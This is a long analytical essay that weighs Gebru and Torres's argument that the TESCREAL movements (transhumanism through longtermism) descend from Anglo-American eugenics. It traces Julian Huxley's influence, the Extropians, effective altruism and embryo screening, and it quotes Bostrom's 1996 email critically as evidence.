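# Gebru and Torres's claim that TESCREAL ideologies descend from Anglo-American eugenics

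## What Gebru and Torres claim

TESCREAL is an acronym for seven movements: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres use it for what they regard as one connected body of thought behind the effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a computer system able to do most or all intellectual tasks. In their paper "The TESCREAL bundle", published in the online journal First Monday in April 2024, they argue that these movements grew out of the eugenics of twentieth-century Britain and America, still carry its aims and prejudices, and explain much of why technology companies want AGI.

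### The authors and the path to publication

Gebru co-led Google's ethical AI research team until 2020. According to Democracy Now!'s *Deep Unlearning* (2026), Google fired her that year for writing a paper on the costs and biases of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. She then founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which she still directs.

Torres used to belong to the community they now criticise. In Mindplex's interview *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, Torres recalled encountering transhumanism in the mid-2000s, publishing a critique of it, and then coming to support it, largely because the technologies seemed inevitable. For roughly a decade afterwards, nearly all of Torres's academic work promoted longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. They published dozens of articles defending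 it and spoke at the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre directed by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In Truthdig's *‘Before It’s Too Late, Buddy’*, Torres dates their break with the community to just before Christmas 2019. They published a long critique in the magazine Aeon two years later. Torres therefore knows the literature and many of the people at first hand, and writes as a declared opponent.

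In the transcript of a live event in July 2023, Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Gebru said that she had approached Torres because she wanted to write about "the eugenics angle of the whole AGI movement". The acronym began as a shorthand, because spelling out each person's links to several movements had made the draft unmanageable. Torres gave the example of Bostrom, a transhumanist who took part in the Extropian movement, expects the singularity, has close ties to Rationalists and effective altruists, and helped to found longtermism.

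Torres set out the acronym in a Twitter thread in March 2023. By 24 May the accusation had reached the press, in People of Color in Tech's *Tech Elite's AI Ideologies Have Racist Foundations, Say AI Ethicists* (2023), which quoted a post by Gebru accusing the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio of having joined the bundle. In June Torres explained the term at length in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*. Gebru and Torres's paper came out on 14 April 2024 in *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power* (2024), a special issue of First Monday edited by Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf. By then the thesis had circulated publicly for a year, partly as a hashtag. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper on anti-Blackness, applies it to the AI safety movement, whose members try to prevent disasters from advanced AI.

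### Eugenics and its two waves

Eugenics is the attempt to improve the human stock by influencing which heritable traits people pass on. The English scientist Francis Galton coined the word in an 1883 book, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. Positive eugenics encourages traits its supporters consider desirable, usually by getting people with those traits to have more children. Negative eugenics prevents people its supporters judge unfit from having children. California practised negative eugenics from 1909 to 1979 by sterilising people against their will. Nazi Germany used the Californian programme as a template, according to Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, a walk-through of Gebru and Torres's paper.

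Gebru and Torres divide the history of eugenics into two waves. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal's (2025) summary of their paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, says the first wave started with Galton and declined in the 1970s, and the second emerged in the 1990s. Supporters of first-wave eugenics hoped to shift the frequency of traits in whole populations over many generations by changing who reproduced, and how much. Galton wrote in 1869 of producing a gifted race "by judicious marriages during several consecutive generations". The second wave emerged after genetic engineering and biotechnology had made it possible, in theory, to alter people within a single generation. The 1990s date is approximate, since Torres described the second wave at the live event as a response to the genetic engineering of the 1970s, with nanotechnology joining the discussion by the 1980s.

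Gebru and Torres distinguish the two waves of eugenics by technique. Philosophers often distinguish instead between eugenics that a state imposes and genetic selection or enhancement that parents or individuals choose, which they call liberal eugenics. Torres classes transhumanism as liberal eugenics, but suspects that a liberal programme would turn out illiberal in practice. Neither wave is defined by coercion, so a freely chosen enhancement can count as eugenics, just as a forced sterilisation does. For readers who think coercion was the main thing wrong with eugenics, the label is therefore a weaker criticism than they might expect.

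### The seven movements

The table follows Torres's descriptions in Truthdig and, for most of the dates, Globaia.

| Movement | Central idea | Leading figures and dates |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should be free, or ought, to use technology to go beyond the present limits of body and mind. | The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word in 1957. The modern movement emerged in the late 1980s and early 1990s. |
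| Extropianism | Intelligence, order and vitality can grow without limit, given technology and free markets. "Extropy" is meant as the opposite of entropy. | Max More and Tom Morrow founded the Extropy Institute; the movement was most active in the early 1990s. |
| Singularitarianism | Self-improving AI will bring about the Singularity, a point after which change outruns human understanding. | Mark Plus coined the word in 1991. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in 2000; Ray Kurzweil published *The Singularity Is Near* in 2005. |
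| Cosmism (modern) | Humans will merge with machines, spread through space and re-engineer the universe. | Ben Goertzel published *A Cosmist Manifesto* in 2010. |
| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better, with the help of probability theory and the study of bias. | Yudkowsky founded the website LessWrong in 2009. |
| Effective altruism | Evidence and calculation can show people how to do the most good with limited resources. | The Centre for Effective Altruism formed in Oxford in 2011 around William MacAskill and Toby Ord. |
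| Longtermism | Improving the far future is a key moral priority or, in the strong form, the most important one. | Bostrom laid the groundwork in 2003. The word dates from 2017, and Hilary Greaves and MacAskill argued for the strong form in 2019. |

Rationalism here means an internet-era community, not the philosophy of Descartes. Modern cosmism shares its name with a nineteenth-century Russian movement, which Torres mentions but does not target.

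Torres calls transhumanism the backbone of the bundle and treats Extropianism, singularitarianism and cosmism as varieties of it. In Torres's account, Rationalists are interested in thinking well because building a technological utopia would require very clever people, and effective altruism is the result of Rationalists turning to ethics. Longtermism grew out of effective altruism during the 2010s and combined the older themes into one moral outlook, supported by arithmetic. Bostrom estimated that the future could hold at least 10<sup>58</sup> digital people in computer simulations. If each of them counts as much as a person alive today, then lowering the chance of human extinction by one part in a trillion trillion is worth 10<sup>34</sup> lives in expectation, compared with a present population of about eight billion.

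Some of the disagreement over the thesis is about definitions. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, a hostile essay in the magazine Asterisk, describes transhumanism as the belief that we should develop technologies to give people longer lives, new senses or great mathematical skill. Torres lists much the same abilities but says the aim is to create "a superior new race of 'posthumans'", which makes transhumanism sound like a breeding programme rather than the branch of medicine Brennan's wording suggests. Definitions of longtermism also vary. MacAskill, as quoted in *The History of AI Rights Research* (2022), calls the long-term future "a key moral priority of our time", which leaves room for other priorities. The glossary of AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) defines longtermism as the idea that far-future effects should dominate decisions, ahead of present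 concerns, a stronger claim that many people who accept MacAskill's could reject.

Membership is defined even more loosely. In the same Truthdig article, Torres first defines a "TESCREAList" as someone who endorses most or all of the bundle, and later as anyone "linked to more than one of these ideologies". A person who gives money to malaria charities on effective altruist advice and reads LessWrong would meet the second definition but not necessarily the first.

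### Method and shared properties

Jaiswal lists three kinds of evidence in the paper: the writings of leading figures in the movement to build AGI, investigative reporting on projects and the money that connects organisations, and histories of eugenics, transhumanism and related subjects. These are sensible sources for what prominent people wrote and whom they funded, but weaker ones for what ordinary members of a movement believe. Finding that out would take a survey or at least a systematic sample.

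Gebru and Torres say the seven movements share four properties. First, they have common historical roots and overlapping communities, with some people, such as Elon Musk and Sam Altman, linked to several of the movements. Second, they have an eschatology, a belief about humanity's ultimate fate, in which advanced technology leads to either paradise or annihilation. Third, discriminatory attitudes from first-wave eugenics, including a preoccupation with IQ, are "pervasive" among them. Fourth, they have great influence, above all in the technology industry, where current and former billionaires have backed them with tens of billions of dollars.

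Torres uses the eschatology to group bitter opponents together: "accelerationists," who want AGI as fast as possible, and "doomers" such as Yudkowsky, who expect it to kill everyone. Torres holds that both want the same future of enhanced minds and settled galaxies, and disagree mainly about how likely AGI is to destroy humanity first. This is a fair observation about several of the people concerned. It also means the TESCREAL bundle has to account for both the push to build AGI and the loudest calls to stop.

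The paper's abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reproduces in part, begins by arguing that nobody can properly test a system whose purpose is undefined, whereas testers can check a system with a specific application against that application. Gebru and Torres then ask why so many people still treat AGI as an unquestioned goal, and they give eugenics as the answer. Neither the engineering argument nor their claims about the harms of current AGI projects depends on that history.

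### The argument in three steps

Gebru and Torres do not number their argument, but the historical part of it separates into three claims.

1. Descent: the seven movements go back, by way of transhumanism, to first-wave eugenics.
2. Continuity: the movements still pursue eugenic aims, and the discriminatory attitudes of the old eugenicists remain widespread among them.
3. Influence: the ideas of these movements are a main reason why companies and their funders are trying to build AGI.

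The claim of descent requires two things to be true. First, eugenicists must have passed something of substance to transhumanism, such as a goal or a way of reasoning, and not only a name. The main evidence for this is Huxley, who was president of the British Eugenics Society. Second, the other movements must have taken that same inheritance from transhumanism. Overlapping membership does not quite establish this, since people can hold two views without having derived one from the other. At the Truthdig event, Gebru allowed that the later part of the acronym, from Rationalism onwards, "does not have to be transhumanist", though longtermists seemed to her very transhumanist. She saw a habit of maximising some quantity of value in all seven movements. Torres agreed that this habit had been hugely influential, but added that one can be a transhumanist, an effective altruist or a longtermist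 without being a utilitarian.

The claim of continuity has two parts, which need different evidence. Whether the movements' aims are eugenic depends on what the movements want and how widely one defines eugenics. Whether discriminatory attitudes persist depends on how many members hold them, and whether they are more common than in comparable groups outside the movements. A few ugly quotations from leaders would be better evidence that such attitudes are present than that they are pervasive. Gebru and Torres also tie continuity closely to descent. In the abstract, as given in DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they say that the framework behind AGI is "rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century" and that "as a result" many of the same discriminatory attitudes survive. They are therefore claiming that descent caused these attitudes, but prejudice among AGI builders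 might instead have come from the wider society or from the narrow social circles that the industry recruits from.

The ideas influenced the AGI race only if, without them, fewer people would have founded or funded AGI companies, or the companies would have set themselves another goal. The ideas need not be the only cause. Torres grants in Truthdig that the profit motive drives Microsoft and Google, but calls the TESCREAL bundle the other, "no less integral" part of the picture. Gebru and Torres likewise write in the abstract only that the framework motivates "much of" the goal of building AGI. Torres makes a stronger claim in *TESCREAL*, a later reference entry, writing that the race "emerged to fulfill the cosmic mission of realizing utopia".

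The ideologies can influence the field without everyone in it being a believer, and Gebru and Torres say outright that many are not. They acknowledge that people working on AGI may not notice how close they are to these views and communities. In words that Jaiswal quotes, they claim that the ideologies drive the AGI race "even though not everyone associated with the goal of ..." to them. Globaia limits the claim to the people who set the goals and fund the work. That argument is defensible, since an engineer can work towards a founder's aim without sharing it, but it requires establishing the motives of a small number of founders and funders case by case.

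One of the three claims can be true while another is false. If historians showed that Huxley's transhumanism had no effect on anyone in the 1990s, the descent claim would fail, but the continuity claim would still hold if a present-day movement had arrived at eugenic aims by itself. If effective altruists turned out to have no eugenic aims and no unusual prejudices, the influence claim would still hold if their money had launched an AGI company. A movement may also descend from eugenics and have dropped everything objectionable in it.

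Gebru and Torres's conclusion that the pursuit of AGI carries on the eugenic tradition requires all three claims. It also requires a link between continuity and influence, namely that the eugenic ideas are the ones that motivated the founders and funders. If fear of a catastrophe or the hope of curing diseases motivated them instead, the movements could be partly eugenic and influential without AGI being a eugenic project.

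## The line of descent from Julian Huxley to longtermism

The claim of descent starts with Julian Huxley (1887–1975), an evolutionary biologist, brother of the novelist Aldous Huxley and one of the best-known scientists in Britain. His 1942 book *Evolution: The Modern Synthesis* combined Darwin's theory with the mathematics of genetics, and after the Second World War he became the first director-general of UNESCO. Riskin (2026), in *Eugenics and the Modern Synthesis, Part II*, writes that he "personifies the conjunction of genetics, eugenics, and the modern synthesis". Nobody seriously disputes that he was a eugenicist, but there is disagreement over what later transhumanists got from him and how much of it reached the other TESCREAL ideologies.

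### Huxley's eugenics

The fullest account is *Julian Huxley, Evolutionism and the History of Transhumanism* (2025) by the historian Ingrid Dunér, who worked through Huxley's private papers. According to Dunér, Huxley became a fellow of the Eugenics Society in 1925, joined its council in 1931, and served as vice-president from 1937 to 1944 and president from 1959 to 1962. In the 1920s he wanted to segregate and sterilise people then called "feebleminded". He thought society should control "the individual's right to bring children into the world", and urged the British government to copy Sweden's state Institute for Racial Biology.

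He also tried to put this into practice. In 1929 he and the psychiatrist C. P. Blacker planned a sterilisation clinic at a London hospital, but gave up because its legality was doubtful. A year later he joined the society's committee for legalising eugenic sterilisation, but Britain never legalised it. Huxley said the operation should be voluntary, but in a 1931 book he and H. G. Wells wrote that people they called "unteachables" could be "bribed or otherwise persuaded" to accept it.

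Huxley disagreed with many eugenicists of his day about race. In 1935 he and the anthropologist A. C. Haddon published *We Europeans*, which attacked Nazi race theory and argued that "race" had no scientific meaning for humans and that the mixing of populations had been good. Huxley also blamed the shorter stature of the poor on bad conditions rather than bad heredity. But he had expressed racist views in the 1920s, particularly after living in America, and a year after *We Europeans* he still thought ethnic groups might differ genetically in intelligence and temperament. He wanted to equalise living conditions so that eugenicists could see which differences were hereditary and start to work on those. To the end of his life he favoured discouraging people he considered genetically "defective" from having children.

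In his 1957 essay "Transhumanism", Huxley described humanity as the "managing director" of evolution. He wrote that the species could transcend itself as a whole, with "man remaining man" but realising new possibilities of his nature. The passages that later writers usually quote do not specify a technique for achieving this. In Truthdig's *Longtermism and Eugenics*, Torres presents the technique as genetic by joining the essay's best-known sentence to other phrases of Huxley's, about controlling "the mechanisms of heredity" and using "a method of genetic change". Dunér reports that the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* instead takes Huxley to have meant mainly social and cultural improvement.

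Huxley's other writings favour Torres's reading. In 1936 he predicted that eugenics would become part of "the religion of the future". Fifteen years later, in the private note where he first tried out the word "transhumanism", he proposed it as a name for "the religion of the future". He did want social reform, but he also wanted biological enhancement, and Dunér thinks he went as far as imagining superhumans or even a new species.

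### Who coined the word

Torres has traced the idea of transhumanism to Huxley's book *Religion Without Revelation*, first published in 1927. The word appeared later, and Dunér found it in a note of 11 February 1951. Huxley had come across "transhumanised" in T. S. Eliot's play *The Cocktail Party*, and he wanted to replace his previous label, "evolutionary humanism", with one more focused on the future. He used "transhumanism" publicly in a Washington lecture that April and brought it to a wider readership in 1957.

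The mistake probably arose because Huxley also published a revised edition of *Religion Without Revelation* in 1957, and people attached the word to the original edition. Transhumanists have made the same mistake. Dard and Moatti (2016), in *Aux origines du mot transhumanisme*, find it in Nick Bostrom's 2005 article "A History of Transhumanist Thought".

The 1920s are a reasonable date for the idea of transhumanism, as opposed to the word. Huxley wrote in 1923 that evolution could become conscious of itself through the human mind, and Dunér shows that he worked out much of his transhumanism decades before he named it. The choice of year matters little, since he was an active eugenicist in 1927, 1951 and 1957.

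Others used the word "transhumanism" before Julian Huxley. The French engineer Jean Coutrot gave a talk on "transhumanisme" at a conference in May 1939, and Dunér dates his first use to 1937. Coutrot used the word vaguely, sometimes for an ideology that would unite people of different psychological types and sometimes for a humanism that would keep evolving as humans changed. He was a friend of Aldous Huxley, so the word may have passed from him to Julian through Aldous, or in the other direction. Dard and Moatti doubt that anyone will ever settle the matter. The Canadian writer W. D. Lighthall also used the word in 1940, to describe the thought of St Paul.

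Even if Coutrot coined the word "transhumanism" before Huxley, it would still have eugenic associations, because Coutrot's circle included the surgeon Alexis Carrel, who was a eugenicist.

### From Huxley to the Extropians

Max More and Tom Morrow started the journal *Extropy* in 1988, thirteen years after Huxley's death. More says he coined "transhumanism" in its modern sense in 1990, and that Huxley's use of the term came to light only years later. Natasha Vita-More, another founder of the movement, calls the connection with Huxley a "misconception". The historian Elise Bohan also rejects the link, though Dunér points out that Bohan relies here on More's and Vita-More's own remarks. A web page titled *Julian Huxley and Transhumanism* credits Huxley with the word, and More and his colleagues with its modern sense.

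Early issues of *Extropy* make More's account hard to accept as it stands. His 1990 essay on transhumanism came with a reading list that included Albert Rosenfeld's *Prolongevity II*, which mentions "Sir Julian Huxley's 'trans-humans'". In 1991 the journal printed a glossary that credited "transhuman" to Huxley and "transhumanism" to More. But Huxley coined "transhumanism", and "transhuman" was older. By 1993 the entry no longer mentioned Huxley. More could still have arrived at the word by himself, but within about a year he knew of Huxley's connection with the vocabulary.

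Dunér's evidence also shows how Huxley's language could have reached the Extropians through other people's books. In 1965 the American author D. S. Halacy borrowed "the transhuman" from Huxley in *Cyborg: Evolution of the Superman*, a book about improving the body with implants and machines. The book appears on reading lists kept by Fereidoun Esfandiary, a futurist who taught in New York and renamed himself FM-2030. Esfandiary made "transhuman" popular, and More favourably reviewed Esfandiary's *Are You a Transhuman?* in *Extropy* in 1989, the year before More's own essay.

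This line of descent passed on a word and a picture of a superior being, but rather little about heredity. Robert Ettinger, who founded cryonics, the practice of freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them, provides better evidence of a specifically eugenic inheritance. He wrote of "transhumanity" in his 1972 book *Man into Superman*, and complained that earlier eugenicists had expected change to come too slowly, when genetic engineering could bring improvements within the existing generation. He kept their goal of better human biology but replaced their method. Max More recommended this book as well.

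The ideas of eugenicists other than Huxley could also have reached *Extropy*. More's list included *Infinite in All Directions* by the physicist Freeman Dyson, who acknowledged debts to H. G. Wells and the biologist J. B. S. Haldane, both of whom had supported some form of eugenics. Gebru and Torres could therefore concede a good deal about Huxley and still argue that transhumanism drew on his scientific circle.

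Like Huxley, the Extropians thought that humans are unfinished, that evolution is speeding up and that people should take charge of it. They disagreed with him about who should be in charge. Huxley thought in terms of the species and, especially in the 1930s, wanted a scientific elite to plan society. Max More rejected central control, favoured free markets and regarded the death of the individual as the greatest evil. The later transhumanists could also imagine minds without biological bodies, which Huxley never did. An article in Seen and Unseen calls transhumanism "just eugenics in a new guise" and introduces Huxley through his part in a 1962 London meeting on the future of man. His presence there is good evidence of what he believed, but little evidence of what the Extropians, who founded their journal 26 years later, believed.

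Bostrom's 2005 history gives transhumanism a more flattering ancestry. According to Dunér, he credits Huxley with the word, emphasises the movement's roots in rational humanism, and dismisses the goal of a centrally imposed better world as "passé". Dunér objects that no Enlightenment thinker could have regarded humanity as an unfinished biological species, because that idea requires Darwin. She is right, and Bostrom's history leaves out something important. But many Darwinians were not eugenicists, so her objection links transhumanism only to evolutionary biology, not to the Eugenics Society.

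There are also signs that transhumanists adopted Huxley as an ancestor after the fact. In April 1998, a thread on the Extropians' mailing list was titled "The first transhumanist: Julian Huxley". One member wrote there that "as far as I can tell" Huxley coined the term, in a message that Broderick (1998) answered in *Re: The first transhumanist: Julian Huxley*. The member's hedge suggests that the word's origin was not yet common knowledge among transhumanists, ten years after the journal began. By 2008 it seems to have been, since *OED adds “transhumanism”* (2008), a report by the transhumanist think tank the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) on the word's addition to the Oxford English Dictionary, mentions Huxley's coinage only in passing.

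The Extropians therefore seem to have absorbed some of Huxley's language and evolutionary story secondhand, and to have learned about him mostly later. Dunér thinks historians should not leave him out. But she allows that More may have invented transhumanism anew, and she thinks broader cultural and technological trends would most likely have taken the same course if Huxley had never coined the word. Huxley's influence is real, but much looser than "transhumanism was founded by a eugenicist" suggests.

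### Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism

The next links are easier to document, because many of the people are still alive and several founded more than one project. Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute before LessWrong, so Rationalism does have a founder who came from the singularitarian movement and brought his interest in advanced AI with him. However, Rationalism's lessons about probability and bias have other sources, and a reader can adopt them without supporting human enhancement.

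Effective altruism fits the line of descent worst, and the best evidence for this comes from Torres. In Truthdig's article on the acronym, Torres presented the movement as what happened when Rationalists turned to ethics, but Torres's primer, *Longtermism and Eugenics*, traces the altruism to "Famine, Affluence, and Morality", a 1972 article by the philosopher Peter Singer. Singer asked readers to imagine a child drowning in a nearby pond. Most people would ruin a good pair of shoes to save the child, and Singer saw no moral difference between that child and one starving on the other side of the world. The "effective" part came in the 2000s, when William MacAskill, Toby Ord and a few others began to compare how much good different charities do with the same money.

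Singer's argument for famine relief does not depend on heredity, intelligence or a future race of posthumans. Disability-rights campaigners object to his later view that parents may sometimes end the life of a severely disabled newborn, but the argument for famine relief does not rest on that view. Gebru suggests that a habit of maximising runs through all the TESCREAL ideologies, but this does not show descent from eugenics either, because Jeremy Bentham was recommending the greatest happiness of the greatest number before Francis Galton was born.

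Longtermism has a closer connection. Its calculations about vast numbers of future digital people go back to articles Bostrom wrote in the early 2000s on existential risks, dangers that could end humanity or ruin its future. According to Torres, some effective altruists came across this work around the end of the decade and concluded that it changed whom they should try to help. Torres writes that longtermism was "born in a collision" between effective altruism and Bostrom's work.

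Longtermism grew out of both Bostrom's work and effective altruism. Bostrom was clearly a transhumanist, having co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. Longtermists who rely on his larger estimates of the future population also adopt his picture of a digital posthuman future. Others need not, because ordinary people living on Earth for as long as it stays habitable would far outnumber those alive today. Effective altruism had a separate origin. Someone who buys mosquito nets because of Singer's argument has inherited nothing from Huxley, and Bostrom's later influence on part of the movement does not change where the rest of it came from.

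The strengths in the table concern only whether one movement came from another. They do not measure how eugenic any of the movements is.

| Movement | Link claimed | Kind of link | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | From Huxley and other British eugenicists | Idea, partly through later books | Moderate |
| Extropianism | From earlier transhumanist writers | Idea; More's reading of Ettinger and FM-2030 | Strong |
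| Singularitarianism | From transhumanism | Idea and shared members | Strong |
| Cosmism (modern) | From transhumanism | Idea, with a Russian namesake | Moderate |
| Rationalism | From singularitarianism | Founder (Yudkowsky) | Strong for its interest in AI, weak for its methods |
| Effective altruism | From Rationalism | Shared members | Weak as descent, since Singer is a separate source |
| Longtermism | From transhumanism and effective altruism | Founder (Bostrom) and idea | Strong, but as a merger |

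### The objection that ancestry proves too much

Critics say that even if every link were strong, the argument would commit the genetic fallacy of judging an idea by its origins. The blog essay *Against TESCREALISM* makes this case at length. It points out that Singer, MacAskill and Ord are not eugenicists, and accuses Torres of treating eugenics as a virus that passes from one movement to the next whenever their members mix. On that logic, a man whose great-great-grandfather was a eugenicist would be one too. The essay also cites the influential political philosopher John Rawls, who expressed some support for eugenics, though few people would reject his theory of justice for that reason.

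Huxley's own career provides better examples. He was the first head of UNESCO and a founder of the World Wildlife Fund, and hardly anyone regards heritage sites or panda conservation as eugenic projects. He campaigned for birth control alongside people who wanted it for women's freedom and others who wanted fewer poor children. Marie Stopes, the British pioneer of contraception, belonged to the Eugenics Society from 1912. Human genetics has the closest ties to eugenics. Dunér cites the historian Diane Paul's finding that most pioneers of the field were active eugenicists, who also did much of the early work on inherited disease. If descent from eugenics condemned a project, it would condemn much of modern medicine as well as longtermism.

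Gebru and Torres can answer part of this by asking what each institution kept. UNESCO declined to make Huxley's pamphlet on his evolutionary philosophy an official document, whereas transhumanists still want to redesign the human being. This distinction is fair, but it depends on what the organisations do now rather than on their descent. Human genetics also remains an awkward case, because its researchers kept the eugenicists' subject matter while most of them gave up the eugenic programme.

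The more important reply to the charge of a genetic fallacy is that the paper does not rest on ancestry alone. Gebru and Torres also assert that racism, xenophobia, classism, ableism and sexism "remain widespread within the movement to build AGI", and that the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power. Those claims, if true, are serious whatever Huxley believed. Gebru and Torres then use the history to try to explain these attitudes, which is legitimate.

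An explanation of this kind has to show how the attitudes were passed on, though, and there is little evidence that they spread with the word "transhuman". The books that took the word from Huxley to *Extropy* also passed on the idea of cyborgs, optimism and impatience with human limits, but Dunér's account of them contains little sign of Huxley's views on the "feebleminded" or on ethnic differences in intelligence. If such views are common among people in the TESCREAL bundle today, they may well have come from somewhere else.

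## Whether the movements are a second wave of eugenics

Gebru and Torres accuse the TESCREAL movements of having eugenic aims and of sharing the old eugenicists' prejudices. According to Jaiswal, they say the TESCREAL bundle "exemplifies" second-wave eugenics, and they doubt second-wave eugenicists who claim to have abandoned the old discriminatory attitudes. The aims are easier to judge than the attitudes because the movements' leading figures have published their aims.

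### Free choice and the definition of eugenics

Transhumanists openly want to change human biology, but they say this differs from the old eugenics because parents and individuals would choose the changes themselves. In *Apology for an Old Email*, a January 2023 statement, Bostrom asked himself whether he supported eugenics and answered, "No, not as the term is commonly understood." He pointed out that bioethicists sometimes use the word broadly enough to cover genetic screening for parents having IVF (in vitro fertilisation), an established practice in Britain and the United States. He favoured "wide parental choice", including some uses that would enhance a child rather than treat a disease, but said he would oppose others.

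Critics reply that transhumanists do not leave the choice entirely free. In *The New Eugenics of Transhumanism*, a feminist assessment, Lakshmanan notes that Bostrom and the bioethicists John Harris and Julian Savulescu want individuals rather than governments to decide, yet insist that people are obliged to pursue the posthuman. This obligation is moral rather than legal, like the duty many people think parents have to read to their children. But an appeal to free choice cannot defend mandatory "moral bioenhancement", the use of biology to make people behave better, which Savulescu once advocated, according to Torres's Truthdig essay *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics*.

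Other critics object to the ranking of traits. The philosopher Melinda Hall criticises Bostrom and Savulescu for wanting to transcend the body and to select against stigmatised traits. Biopolitical Philosophy's *Transhumanism is Eugenics for Educated White Liberals* (2023) goes further, treating the description of disability as "impairment" as part of a eugenic ideology, on the grounds that disabled people have a culture worth preserving and enhancement would destroy it. This definition of eugenics is too broad, since a surgeon who restores someone's sight also regards blindness as an impairment. The objection to ranking is harder to answer, because thousands of parents who consult the same scores and share the same prejudices can shift a population in one direction without any official ordering it.

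Whether such choices are eugenic also depends on their purpose. A couple choosing an embryo usually want a healthy or clever child and aren't trying to improve the population. Someone who recommends the practice because it would make society more intelligent does have a eugenic aim, even if every parent is free to refuse. Torres finds something close to this in *What We Owe the Future*, where William MacAskill argued that cloning scientists of Einstein's ability, or engineering people to be better researchers, could make up for a smaller population and keep technology advancing. He said this could work without urging anyone to do it, but the benefit he had in mind was to society.

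The word "eugenics" fits less well the further ahead longtermists look. Toby Ord has written that "forever preserving humanity as it now is may also squander our legacy", but he does not say the change must be genetic. The digital people in Bostrom's largest population estimates would have no genes. Torres calls longtermism "eugenics on steroids" because its supporters would welcome a whole new posthuman population. One could reasonably object to replacing humanity, perhaps more strongly than to eugenics, but that is a different objection.

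### Sterilisation, embryo screening and malaria nets

| | California's forced sterilisations | Embryo screening for intelligence | Malaria nets paid for by effective altruists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Stop people judged unfit from having children | Give parents a child likely to be more intelligent | Prevent illness and death |
| Means | Surgery on about 20,000 people, 1909–1979 | Genetic scores for IVF embryos | Bed nets |
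| Who decides | The state and its institutions | Parents, using a company's ranking | Donors fund the nets; families use them or not |
| Who is judged inferior | Disabled and mentally ill people | Embryos with low scores and, critics say, people with the same traits | Nobody |

California's sterilisation programme was eugenic by any definition, and it may have sterilised more than 20,000 people. In 2021 the state set up a scheme to compensate the survivors.

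Embryo screening is the disputed case. IVF often produces several embryos, and a company can test the DNA of each. It adds up the small statistical effects of many genetic variants into a "polygenic" score for a disease or trait, and parents can use the scores to choose which embryo to implant. A September 2025 article in the magazine *Science & Vie*, listed in a newsletter from the Center for Genetics and Society, described American startups persuading prospective parents that such scores could identify their "best" embryos. In the article, the centre's director, Katie Hasson, warned that "early genetic optimization" confuses care with social selection.

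Torres cites a 2014 paper in which Bostrom estimated that a far more ambitious version of embryo screening, repeated selection, could raise IQ by up to 130 points. Over ten rounds, scientists would pick the most promising embryos and make new ones from their stem cells. That is an average of at most 13 points a round, and a couple who buy a screening test get only one round, with however many embryos they have. Screening for intelligence is liberal eugenics in the philosophers' usage and second-wave eugenics in Gebru and Torres's. Like California's programme, it rests on a judgement about which heritable traits are better, but it involves no sterilisation or coercion.

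Critics also associate the movements with reproductive technology through their wealthy supporters. Biopolitical Times' *The transhumanist philosopher, Silicon Valley money, and lab-made gametes* groups effective altruism, longtermism and transhumanism as movements "with strong links to eugenics" and names Elon Musk and Sam Bankman-Fried among their proponents. A wealthy supporter's interest in this technology is reasonable evidence of what that supporter wants, but poor evidence of what a donor who funds malaria nets wants.

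The nets have no eugenic purpose. They protect poor people regardless of their intelligence, whereas some first-wave eugenicists opposed charity because it kept the "unfit" alive. Torres replies by pointing to the attitudes of donors. At a 2017 workshop on existential risk in Sweden, a professor told Torres that white people could bring themselves to help the global South only by accepting that its inhabitants were genetically inferior through no fault of their own. This horrible story shows that charity does not rule out racism, but a donor's racism would not make distributing nets eugenic.

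Some effective altruists want to apply their methods to heredity. One commenter on *The effective altruist case for using genetic enhancement*, a post on the movement's online forum, proposed promoting embryo screening to prevent very poor cognitive outcomes. The commenter suggested that if screening proved cost-effective in rich countries, effective altruists could help remove barriers to it elsewhere. The commenter also thought that large changes should not happen without consent. This is liberal eugenics aimed at a population, but it was a suggestion on a forum, and nobody there reported a funded programme.

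Torres's harshest example concerns disability. Peter Singer and his co-author wrote in their 1985 book *Should the Baby Live?* that "some infants with severe disabilities should be killed". Torres calls this "eugenics of the darkest sort", partly because the book gives weight to burdens on society. Ableism is a more fitting charge than eugenics, since many severe disabilities are not inherited and ending those infants' lives would not alter the population's heredity. Still, Singer's importance to effective altruism makes the passage serious evidence for Torres's case, much stronger than anything about Huxley.

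### Bostrom's email and apology

The best-known evidence of racial prejudice is an email Bostrom sent to the Extropians' mailing list in 1996, when he was a 23-year-old graduate student in London. In a thread about offensive styles of communication, he wrote "Blacks are more stupid than whites" and added that he liked the sentence and thought it true. He explained that he meant average IQ and said he did not dislike black people. He then used a racial slur to illustrate how most people would hear the sentence.

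Torres came across the email in 2022 and wrote to people who had been in the thread and to Bostrom's long-time collaborator Anders Sandberg. Bostrom published his apology on 9 January 2023, before Torres's article came out. He repudiated the email completely, called the slur "repulsive", and said he had apologised for it within 24 hours in 1996. He blamed unequal education, nutrition and health care for unequal outcomes, sometimes including differences in cognitive capacity. He wrote that whether genes also contribute to differences between groups was not his area of expertise, and he left the question to others.

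Torres concludes from this that Bostrom probably still believes what he wrote. That goes too far, because people can decline to answer a question outside their field. But the email's main claim was about IQ, and it is strange to reject the email "utterly" without saying whether that claim was false. Oxford University investigated and told him in August 2023 that "we do not consider you to be a racist" and that it considered his apology sincere. The email is therefore strong evidence of what Bostrom believed in 1996, but weak evidence of his current views.

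Effective altruism did not exist when Nick Bostrom wrote his email in 1996. The movement's main organisation, the Centre for Effective Altruism, later condemned his words "unequivocally" in its *CEA statement on Nick Bostrom’s email* and said the movement rests on the belief that all people count equally.

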